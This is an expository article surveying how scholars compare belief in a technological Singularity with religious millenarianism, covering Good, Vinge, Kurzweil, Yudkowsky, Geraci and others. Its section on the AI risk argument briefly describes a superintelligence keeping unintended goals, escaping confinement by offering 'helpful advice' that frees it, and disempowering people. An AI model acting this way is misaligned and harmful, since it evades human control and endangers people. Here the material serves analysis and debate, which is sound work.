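# Scholarly readings of singularitarianism as religious or millenarian belief

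## What are singularitarianism and millenarianism?

Singularitarianism is the belief that a technological Singularity is likely and that people should act to bring it about safely. The Singularity is a predicted point at which machines smarter than people improve themselves so fast that human-directed history ends or becomes unpredictable. Millenarianism (or millennialism), a much older phenomenon whose name comes from the study of religion, is the expectation of an imminent, total and collective transformation of life on earth. Since the 1990s, a number of scholars of religion, sociologists and historians have argued that people who await the Singularity repeat the pattern of religious movements that await the end of the present world. Some singularitarians accept the comparison, but according to *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (Hughes 2012),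 most reject it angrily and insist that they are only extrapolating from evidence.

### The Singularity from Good to Kurzweil

The idea began as an argument about machine design. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

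The best-known statement of the Singularity idea is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), a paper by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Good had not used the word "Singularity". Vinge credited the mathematician John von Neumann with an earlier use, but thought that von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered greater-than-human intellect the essential feature. He listed four ways it could arrive: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks could "wake up" together with their users, interfaces could link people and computers so closely that the pair counts as superhuman, or biologists could improve the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

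Vinge expected a break in history by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people run trials in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials faster still would surpass people roughly as people surpass other animals, and Vinge concluded that existing models of the future would be useless past that point. He thought economic and military competition would defeat any ban on building such a mind, doubted that anyone could confine it, and named the physical extinction of humanity as one possible outcome. He also acknowledged that he could be wrong if the brain's computing capacity were far greater than most researchers believed, in which case hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and no runaway growth in intelligence would follow.

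In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil extended trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and predicted that the Singularity would come in about 2045. He expected people to merge with machines, live far longer and "upload" their minds by copying them into computers. Kurzweil divides cosmic evolution into six epochs. According to Crockford's summary in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* (2021), the universe itself becomes intelligent in the last one. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci named this kind of writing "Apocalyptic AI".

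Vinge's and Kurzweil's accounts of the Singularity do not fit together well. The self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted talk of the Singularity into three schools, which are accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good, and Yudkowsky himself). The three support one another in modest form but conflict in strong form. Anyone who extends today's curves to describe the year 2099 denies both that what follows the Singularity is unpredictable and that progress will change pace once machines do the thinking. A scholar who compares "the Singularity" with a religious belief therefore needs to say whose Singularity it is, because a dated forecast of immortality is very different from a claim that nobody can see past a certain point.

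### How singularitarians split from other transhumanists

Singularitarians came out of transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and weak intellect. The biologist Julian Huxley coined the term "transhumanism", and the present movement took shape in California in the late 1980s around the philosopher Max More and his Extropy Institute, whose members combined anarcho-capitalist politics with hopes of indefinite life. *The Extropian Principles* (More 1998) places transhumanists beside humanists, as people who favour reason and progress and base their values on human well-being, without external religious authority. In the late 1990s the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was more academic and less excited about the near future. Hughes argues that the association left room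 for a "millennialist spinoff sect", the singularitarians, when it gave up the message of imminent transformation.

Hughes reports that most singularitarians expect the Singularity by 2050, but only a minority of transhumanists do. A person can want a longer life and a better memory without expecting a sudden break in history. Hughes calls singularitarians a "sect", but he writes as a rival. He belongs to the movement's left wing, and he was writing after libertarians and singularitarians had pushed the left off the association's board in 2009.

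Mark Plus coined the word "singularitarian", according to the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, and Yudkowsky asked him for it when he decided to build a movement. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) includes four principles in the word's definition. "Singularity" is the belief itself, which Yudkowsky expected to reshape the person who holds it. "Activism" means that a singularitarian must work to create greater-than-human intelligence, not merely think it probable. "Ultratechnology" means that the event is natural and that people bring it about by technical means, or "button-pushing", rather than through ritual or destiny. "Globalism" means that singularitarians must be willing to share whatever fate they foresee for everyone else, so a person who hopes to be the first uploaded mind and abandon the rest of humanity is not a singularitarian. Yudkowsky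 denied that these principles were articles of faith. He did not object to members with religious motives, provided that they kept those motives out of the engineering.

The *Principles* still contain material that supports a religious reading. One of the further principles, which Yudkowsky offered as description rather than definition, is "Apotheosis", the possibility of endless growth and endless life for every human being. He conceded there that superintelligences might have no reason to be fond of people and might break them up into "spare atoms", but he still thought humanity's best chance lay in creating the Singularity as fast as possible. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he considered whether such a mind would be safe or hostile and how to design a benevolent one. Yudkowsky has since told readers to forget the word Singularity, and he calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely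 obsolete", so the *Principles* are good evidence of what an early singularitarian believed but not of what he believes now. The meaning of "singularitarian" has also shifted. Kurzweil applied the word to himself in a chapter title, and some writers use it for anyone who predicts a Singularity.

### The AI risk argument

The same writers also supplied the parts of an argument that many people now hold with no interest in the Singularity. It has four premises:

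1. People can build a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than they are at nearly every intellectual task.
2. Its goals may differ from the ones its builders intended.
3. It would tend to keep those goals, and people could not reliably stop it from pursuing them.
4. Many goals are easier to reach if people are powerless or dead.

The conclusion is that building a superintelligence could cost people their control of the future, or their lives.

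Each premise has had opponents. Vinge cites the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle as critics of the idea that machines can think at all, which bears on the first premise. Yudkowsky once felt sure that a superintelligent mind would be ethical in a sense that people would recognise as kindness, and if that were so, the second premise would matter much less. He later illustrated the third premise with the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people because he does not now want people killed. By the same reasoning, a mind able to rewrite itself would tend to protect its original goals. The engineer Eric Drexler argued that builders could hold such a mind in check with rules or physical confinement. Vinge replied with a thought experiment in which a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers eventually finds "helpful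 advice" that incidentally sets him free. The fourth premise generalises the "spare atoms" worry, and it fails if the machine values people for their own sake.

The four premises don't mention mind uploading or a promised paradise, and they would be unaffected if nobody could ever copy a mind into a computer and no machine could ever cure ageing. They also don't depend on a date or on Kurzweil's curves. Crockford notes that Bostrom rejects predictions of a Singularity and keeps only the intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is a more recent example. It treats Good's runaway as a policy problem, with difficulties that include seizure of power by whoever controls superintelligence, new weapons and the rights of digital beings, and it warns that many of these will not go well by default. People have often held both the hope of paradise and the fear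 of catastrophe, as Yudkowsky did in 2000, but a person can drop either and keep the other.

### Millenarianism

Millenarianism takes its name from a passage in the Book of Revelation in which Christ and resurrected martyrs reign for a thousand years before the final judgement. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021), an entry in the *Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements*, lists comparable hopes outside Christianity, including Muslim expectation of the Mahdi and Buddhist expectation of Maitreya, the next Buddha.

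The classic definition is the work of Norman Cohn, a historian of revolutionary movements in medieval and Reformation Europe. Cohn's millenarians expect a salvation with five features:

- collective: the faithful enjoy it as a group;
- earthly: it happens here and not in heaven;
- imminent: it will come soon, and suddenly;
- total: it makes life on earth perfect, where a reformer would settle for better;
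- miraculous: supernatural agencies bring it about.

Catherine Wessinger, who studies new religious movements at Loyola University New Orleans, found Cohn's list too narrow. In *Why Study Millennialism Today?* (2024), she points to movements whose members expect something short of perfection, or salvation in heaven, or help from agents they do not regard as supernatural. Her definition keeps the imminent passage to a collective salvation, in which the faithful escape the unpleasant limits of the human condition, but requires only a "divine or superhuman" agent or plan. It includes groups that expect rescue by extraterrestrials, and would seem to include those that expect it from a benevolent superintelligence, which Cohn's would not.

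Wessinger also distinguishes two forms of the belief. Catastrophic millennialists see humanity in constant decline and expect a superhuman agent to destroy the present world and make a new one. Progressive millennialists see humanity improving and expect people to bring about collective salvation themselves, following a divine or superhuman plan. She came to the distinction through Annie Besant, a British Theosophist and campaigner for Indian home rule, who believed in human progress but also announced the coming of a messianic World Teacher. Progressive millennialists can be impatient or violent. Besant thought the new civilisation was close at hand, and Wessinger counts Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which about thirty million people starved, among the progressive cases. Scholars use a further term, avertive apocalypticism, for the belief that a catastrophe is coming but people can still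 prevent it, whether by prayer or by violence.

Wessinger (1997), in *Millennialism With and Without Mayhem*, proposed the terms "catastrophic" and "progressive" to replace "premillennial" and "postmillennial", which fit only Christianity. Premillennialists expect Christ to return before the thousand years and set up the kingdom himself. Postmillennialists expect him to return afterwards, once people have established the kingdom by following God's plan. According to RedeemTV's *Caught up to meet Jesus in the clouds*, most American evangelicals held the postmillennial view until the preacher John Nelson Darby's teaching began to displace it in the 1830s. The gibe "rapture of the nerds" refers to a central part of that teaching, the Rapture, in which Christ takes believers up into immortal bodies and leaves everyone else to face a great tribulation.

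Writers on technology often mean something weaker by millenarianism. Crockford, also writing for the *Critical Dictionary*, uses the word in what she calls a "looser sense", for a predicted sudden change that either perfects humanity or destroys it. She likens the optimistic version to postmillennialism, since people create the golden age by their own efforts, and classes the pessimistic version as apocalyptic. This definition requires neither a supernatural agent nor salvation, so a forecast of human extinction counts as millenarian. It would not count on Cohn's list, because it offers nobody salvation. Calling AI forecasts millenarian can therefore be close to trivial or quite bold, depending on the definition.

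### Five claims in one comparison

Someone who calls belief in the Singularity religious may be making any of five claims, which require different evidence. Resemblance is the claim that the beliefs look like religious ones, which a reader can check by comparing the texts. Descent is the claim that the beliefs come from religious ones, and to support it a historian has to trace how the ideas were passed on. The British Academy's *Norman Rufus Colin Cohn* (2009) records that Cohn made this kind of claim about politics when he traced Nazi and Communist apocalyptic beliefs to medieval heresy. Function is the claim that the beliefs serve the purposes of a religion, such as giving meaning and forming a community, and testing it requires observing believers. Motive is the claim that people hold the beliefs for religious reasons, such as a longing for salvation. Falsity is the claim that the forecast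 is less likely to be true, which critics usually infer from one of the other four.

Forecasts about comets show that each of these claims can be true without the others. Suppose an astronomer interested only in orbits calculates, correctly, that a comet will strike the earth in ten years and end civilisation. The forecast closely resembles an apocalypse, but none of the other four claims is true of it. If the comet is harmless, the resemblance disappears, but each of the other four can still be true. The table that gives the comet's next return may descend from lists of omens that temple priests once kept, though the astronomers who use it neither know nor care. Amateurs may meet every week to look out for the comet and get from their club what their neighbours get from church. A devout astronomer may work out its path in order to admire God's handiwork, and get the date right. A clerk may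 get the date wrong by dropping a minus sign.

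## How closely do Singularity forecasts match Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief?

Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, compared early Jewish and Christian writings with recent popular science books about robots. He found that in both, people feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) adds that the ancient writers thought God had fixed the outcome in advance, while the modern ones think evolution guarantees it.

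His ancient sources are the letters of Paul, the Book of Revelation, and the Jewish works 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch. His main modern sources are *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) by Hans Moravec, a roboticist who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by Kurzweil.

### Geraci's four parallels

Ancient apocalyptic writers and Singularity forecasters are both unhappy with the world as it is, but for different reasons. The ancient writers believed that evil powers were making good people suffer and that God would soon defeat them. 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch, written in the decades after Rome destroyed the Jerusalem Temple in 70 CE, ask why God had let the wicked win. Moravec and Kurzweil complain about the body. People learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades, and Moravec calls the "wanton loss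 of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death. Geraci sees a dualism behind this complaint, in which the mind is valuable and the body holds it back. Moravec blames these limits on slow neurons and bodies that wear out, not on an evil power.

The parallel between the two new worlds is closer. The ancient writers expected a transcendent kingdom free of evil, and Moravec and Kurzweil expect a virtual world where uploaded people live among superintelligent machines. Thinking machinery then spreads across the cosmos, which Moravec calls a "Mind Fire" and Kurzweil calls the universe "waking up". Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add that the new world arrives in two stages in both. In Revelation, the thousand-year reign comes first, and then God destroys the old earth and creates the New Jerusalem. In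 Moravec's account, robots first give people a life of "comfortable tribalism", which Geraci compares to the Garden of Eden, and only later do uploaded minds leave biological life behind. This is the most specific of the parallels, because few people who hope for a better world expect two successive paradises. Geraci and Robinson take the match as a sign of "obvious influence", but showing influence requires evidence beyond the similarity itself.

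The third parallel is the purified body. Paul told the Corinthians that the dead would rise imperishable and that the living would be changed "in the twinkling of an eye". Hughes sets this passage beside Isaiah's prophecies of resurrection. Moravec and Kurzweil expect people to copy their minds into robots, and later to do without robots. Kurzweil writes that a virtual body "will do just fine" in a virtual environment. Both men also expect the dead to return. A powerful enough computer could simulate a dead person in such detail that the copy would be as good as the original, if a person is a pattern in the brain and not a particular body.

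That proviso loosens the parallel. Paul says the dead will receive a better body, while Kurzweil expects that uploaded people will eventually need no physical body. Geraci and Robinson report that the theologian Noreen Herzfeld argued in 2002 that advocates of a posthuman future are at odds with most Christian promises of transcendence. The writers Geraci studies also disagree with one another. Kevin Warwick, an engineer, expects people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains, and the AI writer David Levy does not say precisely what will happen.

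The last point of comparison is the guarantee that the end will come. Kurzweil proposes a "law of accelerating returns", by which evolution speeds up because each stage supplies better tools for making the next. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, so the law covers both. The computer scientist Hugo de Garis, whom Geraci also cites, goes further and wonders whether physics makes superintelligence inevitable. Geraci adds that these writers consider the outcome good as well as inevitable; an inevitable trend towards something bad would be no comfort. Unlike a divine promise, a law of this kind is a generalisation from data and would be false if the curves flattened. In the books, however, it plays much the same part as God's plan, because it assures the reader that the end is near and already settled.

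Geraci's four parallels do not include the judgement that separates the righteous from the wicked, a prominent feature of ancient apocalyptic writing. Moravec and Kurzweil describe no obvious equivalent, although Hughes thinks he has found one in Moravec's work.

### How far the ideas had spread

Geraci cares about the resemblance because he thinks these books shape how the public sees robots and which projects governments pay for. For his 2010 book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*, he interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the online world Second Life. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. Many of the older faculty knew Moravec, and many had read *Mind Children*. Most of the graduate students had arrived after he left, but quite a few knew the ideas from science fiction.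 Geraci does not claim that their work depended on these ideas, and he says that faith in uploading has little to do with building a firefighting robot.

Geraci also surveyed robotics enthusiasts, with promotion from robots.net and other outlets, and found that 30 percent had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book. Moravec and Kurzweil were by far the most popular authors. The figure is hard to interpret because Geraci's article does not give the number of respondents, and people who answer a survey about robots on a robotics website probably read more about robots than other hobbyists do. The figure also doesn't measure belief, since some respondents may have read books such as *Mind Children* in order to argue with them.

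Much of his other evidence has the same weakness. In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine with a circulation of more than 385,000, published a special report on the Singularity. Most contributors thought it was distant or impossible, and only two essays were in favour. Geraci argues that the editors would not have run the report unless they thought the topic worth serious debate. That is fair, but editors also commission articles on ideas they expect to see refuted. He also points to a 2007 report by the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress, which cited Kurzweil and discussed the Singularity, and to Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded at a NASA research park in California with money from Google. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on the university's first graduate programme. Some of them surely believed in the Singularity, but Hughes notes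 that entrepreneurs spend tens of thousands of dollars there to meet one another and venture capitalists as well as to absorb the vision. Geraci shows that the ideas were well known by 2010 and had attracted money, but not how many people held them.

### The Rapture and the people left behind

In *The Singularity and the Rapture*, Cole-Turner (2012) compares Kurzweil with modern rather than ancient Christians, mainly Hal Lindsey, the American evangelical who wrote *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) with Carole C. Carlson. Jesus had said that "this generation" would not pass away until the prophecies came true. Lindsey took this to mean the generation that saw the rebirth of Israel in 1948, and concluded that they could all come true within about forty years. Cole-Turner finds that Kurzweil and Lindsey both expect great changes within a generation, in distinct stages that people can know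 in advance.

| Stage | Lindsey | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Political crises grow worse in the Middle East | Technical progress speeds up |
| 2 | The Rapture: Christ takes believers into the sky and gives them bodies that do not age | People upload their minds |
| 3 | Seven years of tribulation under the Antichrist | The Singularity |
| 4 | Christ returns, judges the dead and reigns for a thousand years | Intelligence fills the matter in our region of the universe |
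| 5 | Some people rebel, and Christ defeats them | Possibly, this intelligence departs for a universe of its own |
| 6 | Christ makes a new heaven and a new earth | The whole universe becomes intelligent and creates others |

Only the second and last rows describe similar events, although the two columns are about the same length. Cole-Turner also finds the departure in the fifth row, which Kurzweil takes from the futurist John Smart, oddly reminiscent of the Rapture. Kurzweil's forecast has no tribulation, Antichrist or judgement. Secular plans can also have stages and a date, as a space agency's plan for landing people on Mars does.

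For Cole-Turner, the main difference is the role of humans. In Lindsey's account, people play almost no part beyond accepting or rejecting Jesus, and technology only makes their troubles worse. In Kurzweil's, people use technology to bring about the Singularity. Cole-Turner warns against overstating the contrast, because people also play a smaller part in Kurzweil's account once superhuman intelligence takes over. Both men expect a superhuman power to complete the transformation, though Lindsey's God is there from the beginning and Kurzweil's godlike intelligence comes into existence along the way.

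The closeness of the match also depends on which Christian a scholar chooses for comparison. Cole-Turner discusses two other best-selling American pastors, Rick Warren and Rob Bell. Warren considers it futile to work out when Christ will return, and Bell believes that God wants human partners in renewing this world. Cole-Turner considers Kurzweil's confidence in a good ending closer to their views than to Lindsey's. In his reading, Lindsey's closest secular counterpart is Vinge, who predicts a superhuman intelligence that may or may not be benevolent.

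Hughes finds a parallel to the Last Judgement in singularitarian belief. He writes that most singularitarians have a "Left Behind" expectation, a phrase from the title of a best-selling novel about the Rapture. They think that they and other well-connected technical people will merge with superintelligence, but they disagree about what will happen to everyone else. His best evidence is a passage in Moravec's *Robot*. Moravec expects humanity's artificial descendants to spread into space and grow unlike us, until their activities perhaps threaten the earth's continued existence. He writes that an entity that cannot keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", and that others will use its space and materials. He adds that this may be the routine fate of humans who "dally too long on slow Earth". Hughes reads the passage as predicting tribulation and damnation for late adopters and the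 millennium for the elect.

The reading works well in outline, since Moravec has two groups, a deadline and a terrible fate for those who miss it. But Moravec divides people by speed, whereas Lindsey divides them by faith. A devoted reader of Moravec who could not afford to leave would be eaten, while a scoffer who left in time would survive. Moravec's machines also consume the slow for their materials, not to punish them.

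There is much less evidence for the larger claim, about what most singularitarians expect. Hughes cites a novel, *The Rapture of the Nerds* by Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross, but no survey. Yudkowsky's principle of globalism excluded anyone who hoped to escape alone, and Hughes himself says few singularitarians are as optimistic as Kurzweil about the average person's prospects.

### Kurzweil's forecast and Cohn's five features

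Cohn drew up his list of features with medieval and Reformation movements in mind, so it makes a fairer test than a list drawn up for comparison with books about robots. Kurzweil's forecast best fits the feature "imminent". In 2005 he put the Singularity forty years away, within the lifetime of many of his readers. The fit with "sudden", another of Cohn's features, is less certain because Kurzweil's curves are smooth, although the last stretch of exponential growth would feel sudden to people living through it.

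Kurzweil forecasts a salvation that is collective in its reach. Hughes summarises it as a connected civilisation of people and machines, with very long lives and an end to problems such as hunger and climate change. Cohn, however, meant by "collective" that the faithful enjoy salvation as a group, and Kurzweil's forecast has no such group.

The future that Singularity forecasts describe is also earthly, at least at first. Cohn used the word to exclude a heaven elsewhere, and a virtual world runs on computers that somebody has to build and power. This complicates Geraci's reading, which treats the same virtual world as the counterpart of a transcendent kingdom. It is defensible to call that world earthly because of its hardware or transcendent because of what its inhabitants experience, but a critic who does both counts the same feature twice as evidence of a match with apocalyptic belief.

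Kurzweil's forecast comes close to being "total" in Cohn's sense, but he expects endless improvement rather than the perfection that Cohn's believers expect. He predicts the end of involuntary death and, eventually, an intelligent universe. But he also writes that the Singularity does not bring infinite computation, and he imagines intelligence later spreading into further universes.

The forecast does not meet the "miraculous" criterion, because it involves no supernatural agency. In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that the words "postbiological" or even "supernatural" best describe the future he expected (the passage is reprinted in The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*), but he was describing how that future would look from the present, not what would cause it.

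Kurzweil's forecast therefore has four of Cohn's five features in some form, but lacks the one most people would consider the mark of religion. It fits Wessinger's definition more closely, because that definition requires only a divine or superhuman agent or plan. A reader who counts the law of accelerating returns as a superhuman plan can class Kurzweil as a progressive millennialist, since he expects people to bring about the good age by continuing improvements already under way.

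That classification makes the ancient books Geraci chose look like an odd match for Kurzweil. In them, God breaks into a corrupt world and overthrows his enemies, which is the catastrophic form of the belief. The ancient writers were hopeful, as Kurzweil is. Domenico Agostini, who studies ancient apocalyptic literature at the University of Naples L'Orientale, says that it was not negative in the ancient world, and Fauria (2025), in *AI apocalypse?*, concludes that hopeful visions of AI are the more apocalyptic ones in the historical sense. But the ancient writers' hope depended on the defeat of an enemy, and Kurzweil has none. The liberal Protestants of the nineteenth century, whom Cole-Turner describes as confident that social and technological progress was inevitable, are a closer match for him than the Book of Revelation is.

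### Which of the singularitarians' differences hold?

In 2012 Hughes found a reply to such comparisons, presumably by a singularitarian, on Wikipedia's page about singularitarianism. The writer grants that the Singularity and the Rapture share some features, including transcendence, but lists ten differences. The five most relevant here are that the Singularity has natural causes, its outcome is uncertain, it depends on what people do, believers get no special privilege, and nobody takes revenge on unbelievers.

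Kurzweil attributes the Singularity to natural causes, and for many singularitarians this settles that his forecast isn't religious. Singularity Utopia (2011), in *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?*, calls the Singularity the opposite of religion because it rests on confidence in human powers, not faith in supernatural ones. Geraci, however, considers the belief that people will become immortal and godlike to be religious whether God or the laws of nature bring it about. The two sides disagree about whether a belief is religious because of what is predicted or because of what is supposed to cause it, so reading Kurzweil more closely can't settle the dispute.

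The two differences about believers and unbelievers also hold for Kurzweil. His argument for simulating the dead concerns patterns in the brain, so it applies equally to someone who thought the Singularity was nonsense and someone who gave money to hasten it. For Lindsey, a person's fate depends on whether they have accepted Jesus. This is probably the largest difference between Kurzweil's forecast and apocalyptic Christianity, and it is absent from Geraci's comparison because judgement is not among his four parallels.

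The remaining two differences do not hold for Kurzweil. He calls an intelligent universe "the destiny of the universe", which leaves little room for an uncertain outcome. He also insists that the trends he describes have continued unhindered through wars, plagues and depressions. Hughes compares this with religious millennialism, in which prophetic history runs its course whatever people do. However, unlike the Rapture, Kurzweil's Singularity needs people, because engineers cause it, though no particular person's decision could prevent it. Singularity Utopia describes a confidence in human powers, which in Kurzweil's version becomes confidence that somebody will always do the work.

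Another item on the Wikipedia list, the absence of "religious trappings", does not fit Kurzweil either. Geraci notes that Kurzweil has called his work a "spiritual quest" and written about the need for a new religion, and Hughes mentions a joke picture in *The Singularity Is Near* that shows Kurzweil as a street prophet of the End Times.

The list describes Vinge and Yudkowsky much better. Vinge allowed for extinction, and Yudkowsky made activism part of the definition of a singularitarian. A singularitarian who answers Geraci with this list is therefore partly defending people Geraci did not write about.

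### Does the choice of books decide the result?

The match is close in the books Geraci studies, largely because of how he defines them. He uses "Apocalyptic AI" for popular science whose authors advocate immortality through uploading and the resurrection of the dead through simulation. Any book that meets this description already contains the new bodies and most of the new world of apocalyptic belief. Good's intelligence explosion requires neither, and Vinge's paper lacks the guarantee found in apocalyptic belief. The parallels are real for one kind of book about the Singularity, but they do not automatically extend to everyone who expects one.

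Widely read books are a reasonable choice of source for Geraci, who wanted to know how religious ideas affect the way the public receives robots. He also cautions against assuming that any system of belief is uniform across a culture. Other writers go wrong when they apply his result to singularitarians in general, or to people who worry about AI but have no interest in uploading.

In a stricter test, researchers would choose texts by a criterion unrelated to their content, such as sales or citations, and look for the same features in a control group, such as popular books on cancer research or space travel. Laments about frail bodies and short lives would presumably appear in the cancer books too, but the double paradise and the resurrection of the dead probably would not. Those two features are therefore better evidence of a distinctive resemblance than alienation is. Neither Geraci nor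 Cole-Turner made such a comparison. Geraci did contrast the Western books with attitudes to robots in Japan, but that contrast is more relevant to where the ideas came from.

Geraci returned to the subject in *Religion among Robots* (2024), after the release of ChatGPT had set off new speculation about human-level AI. His leading examples were still Moravec and Kurzweil, cited from their books of 1988 to 2005, but he reported that the outlook had spread from the United States to other countries. He wrote that he neither supports nor rejects the old or the new promises of immortality. Most of the article is about whether machines equal to human beings would take up religion. Geraci expects that they would, and that people would recognise such machines partly by their wish to join religious communities.

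Other writers still apply the original thesis. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) writes that Moravec, Kurzweil and their "more contemporary emissaries" dream of technology repairing a broken world, extending the life of the body and freeing the mind from its material limits.

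## Did these ideas descend from Christianity?

Geraci claims more than a resemblance. He writes that belief in uploading and in transcendently intelligent machines is the result of pervasive Jewish and Christian apocalyptic beliefs. The parallels alone leave other explanations open. Two writers may think alike because one had read the other, or because both drew on something older, or simply because people who fear death tend to hope for the same things. (Whether a belief's ancestry counts against it is a separate matter.)

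The best evidence of descent is a later writer who quotes or credits an earlier one. Friendships and schooling also count, as do churches and learned societies that pass ideas between generations. Shared vocabulary is weaker evidence, because phrases outlive the beliefs they once expressed. For example, the Irish physicist J. D. Bernal named his 1929 book on the human future *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, after the traditional Christian list of the soul's enemies. But Bernal was a Marxist, and the enemies he meant were physical nature, the body and human psychology.

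### Noble's religion of technology

The historian David Noble makes the broadest claim of descent in *The Religion of Technology* (Noble 1999), first published in 1997. He means the title "literally and historically" (quoted in In Trust's *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*), arguing that modern technology and religion evolved together and that religious belief still runs through engineers' work. He disowns the looser comparison in which technology has its own priests, rituals and articles of faith. He also denies that faith came first and technology replaced it, writing that the two "are merged, and always have been" (quoted in The Frailest Thing's *The Religion of Technology*, 2011).

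Noble begins in the ninth century with the philosopher John Scotus Erigena, who held that the mechanical arts could help restore the likeness to God that Adam had lost in the Fall. In the twelfth century, the Italian monk Joachim of Fiore divided history into ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit, and expected the third to begin soon, on earth. Noble traces these hopes through Francis Bacon and Newton to NASA and AI research.

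There is very good evidence that Bacon drew on Christian ideas. The title page of his *Great Instauration* (1620), a manifesto for experimental science, carries a verse from the Book of Daniel which foretells that knowledge will increase at the time of the end. At the close of the volume, Bacon writes that people lost both their innocence and their command of nature in the Fall, and that religion can repair the first loss and the arts and sciences the second.

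The evidence is thinner for AI. According to The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*, Noble found that a fixation on godlike powers had often inspired AI research. To trace that fixation to Bacon, he has to explain how it reached American laboratories three centuries later. According to a review at Openflows, he proposes that the link was a distinctively American belief in salvation through technology, which grew out of militant Protestantism. But such a general belief would have surrounded every American engineer, including the many who never expected a machine to make them immortal.

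Reviewers also doubted that religion had caused the inventions. Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles' "The Religion of Technology"* points out that the horse collar, better glass-making and the spread of windmills all came before Noble's first major example of a religious justification for technology. Medieval thinkers interested in such things risked being accused of worldliness or even magic, so they had to justify their work as godly. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books adds that most historians would explain modern inventions by international rivalry, corporate profit and personal ambition. Both objections are about why people invent things, though, while the Singularity is a belief about what inventions will do. Even if Christian justifications for technology began as excuses, people who repeated them for centuries could have come to believe them, and later engineers could have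 learned from them to expect paradise from machines.

### Hughes's line from 1626

Hughes covers some of the missing centuries. He says the scientific version began with Bacon's novel *New Atlantis* (1626), whose scientists work to prolong life, restore youth and make new species. In 1769 the French philosopher Denis Diderot imagined taking brains apart and putting them back together later, and suggested that sophisticated machines might have minds. The Marquis de Condorcet proposed in 1795 that people would eventually conquer death and disease as well as oppression. Hughes then turns to a group of scientists in 1920s Britain. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane expected people to choose their own genetic traits, and Bernal expected them to colonise space in modified bodies, with their brains linked to machines. Julian Huxley, who named the movement, was Haldane's friend.

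Hughes holds that Enlightenment thinkers adopted the aspirations of religious millennialists and proposed to fulfil them through science. His own examples make this hard to prove. He calls the aspirations ancient and transcultural, and his first cases include Gilgamesh, the Mesopotamian king who seeks immortality, and a Buddhist prophecy of a kingdom whose people live for 80,000 years. If people who knew nothing of Christianity wanted these things, Condorcet, who was fiercely hostile to the Church, could have wanted them without Christian influence.

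The line of descent also has a gap in the 1950s, when Hughes reports that transhumanist hopes nearly disappeared after the defeat of fascism had discredited anything connected with eugenics. They revived in the 1960s among futurists, the counterculture and people who hoped to have their bodies frozen. Hughes is a transhumanist himself, and members of a movement choose which predecessors to claim. Condorcet is a flattering choice, but claiming him doesn't show that anyone at the Extropy Institute got the idea from him.

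### Fedorov and Teilhard

Two religious thinkers have a stronger claim to be forerunners of singularitarianism than most of the philosophers do. Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian and Orthodox Christian, thought humanity's "common task" was to resurrect every dead ancestor by scientific means and settle other planets to make room for them. He kept the Christian promise of resurrection but expected humans to carry it out. Admirers later called his school of thought cosmism, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel took up the name in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010).

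Fedorov's idea of resurrection is closer to Moravec's than Paul's is, because in both Fedorov and Moravec people or their machines raise the dead. However, the first book-length English translation of Fedorov came out in 1990, two years after Moravec's *Mind Children*. Moravec may have met the idea second-hand, or both men may have adapted the Christian resurrection, which each would have known. Moravec may also have reached the idea independently, from the premise that a person is a pattern. Even a resemblance this specific is therefore poor evidence of direct borrowing.

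The influence of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, is much easier to trace. He taught that evolution moves from matter to life to thought, then joins human minds in a "noosphere", a layer of shared thought around the earth. It ends at the "Omega Point", in union with God. His friend Julian Huxley wrote the introduction to the 1959 English translation of Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man*. The physicist Frank Tipler borrowed the term Omega Point for *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), where he argues that computers at the end of the universe will resurrect everyone who has ever lived. According to Hughes, John Smart, one of Kurzweil's sources, often notes how similar Teilhard's writings are to his own forecast of a "Global Brain", a single mind made up of people and machines.

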